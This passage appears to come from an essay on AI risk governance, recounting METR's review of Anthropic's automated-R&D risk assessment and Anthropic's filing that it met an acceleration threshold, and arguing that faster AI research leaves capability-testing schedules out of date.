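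METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had also crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. A few days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met that threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

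The threshold for automated AI research affects all the others. On the single-level view, faster AI research brings every dangerous ability closer at the same rate. On the tributary model, it speeds up progress mainly in the fields where developers, or their automated researchers, choose to build training, so a company would need to track what its AI is building as well as how fast. Either way, testing schedules designed for the old pace are out of date. If the pace of progress has doubled, six months between biology tests allows as much change as a year used to.
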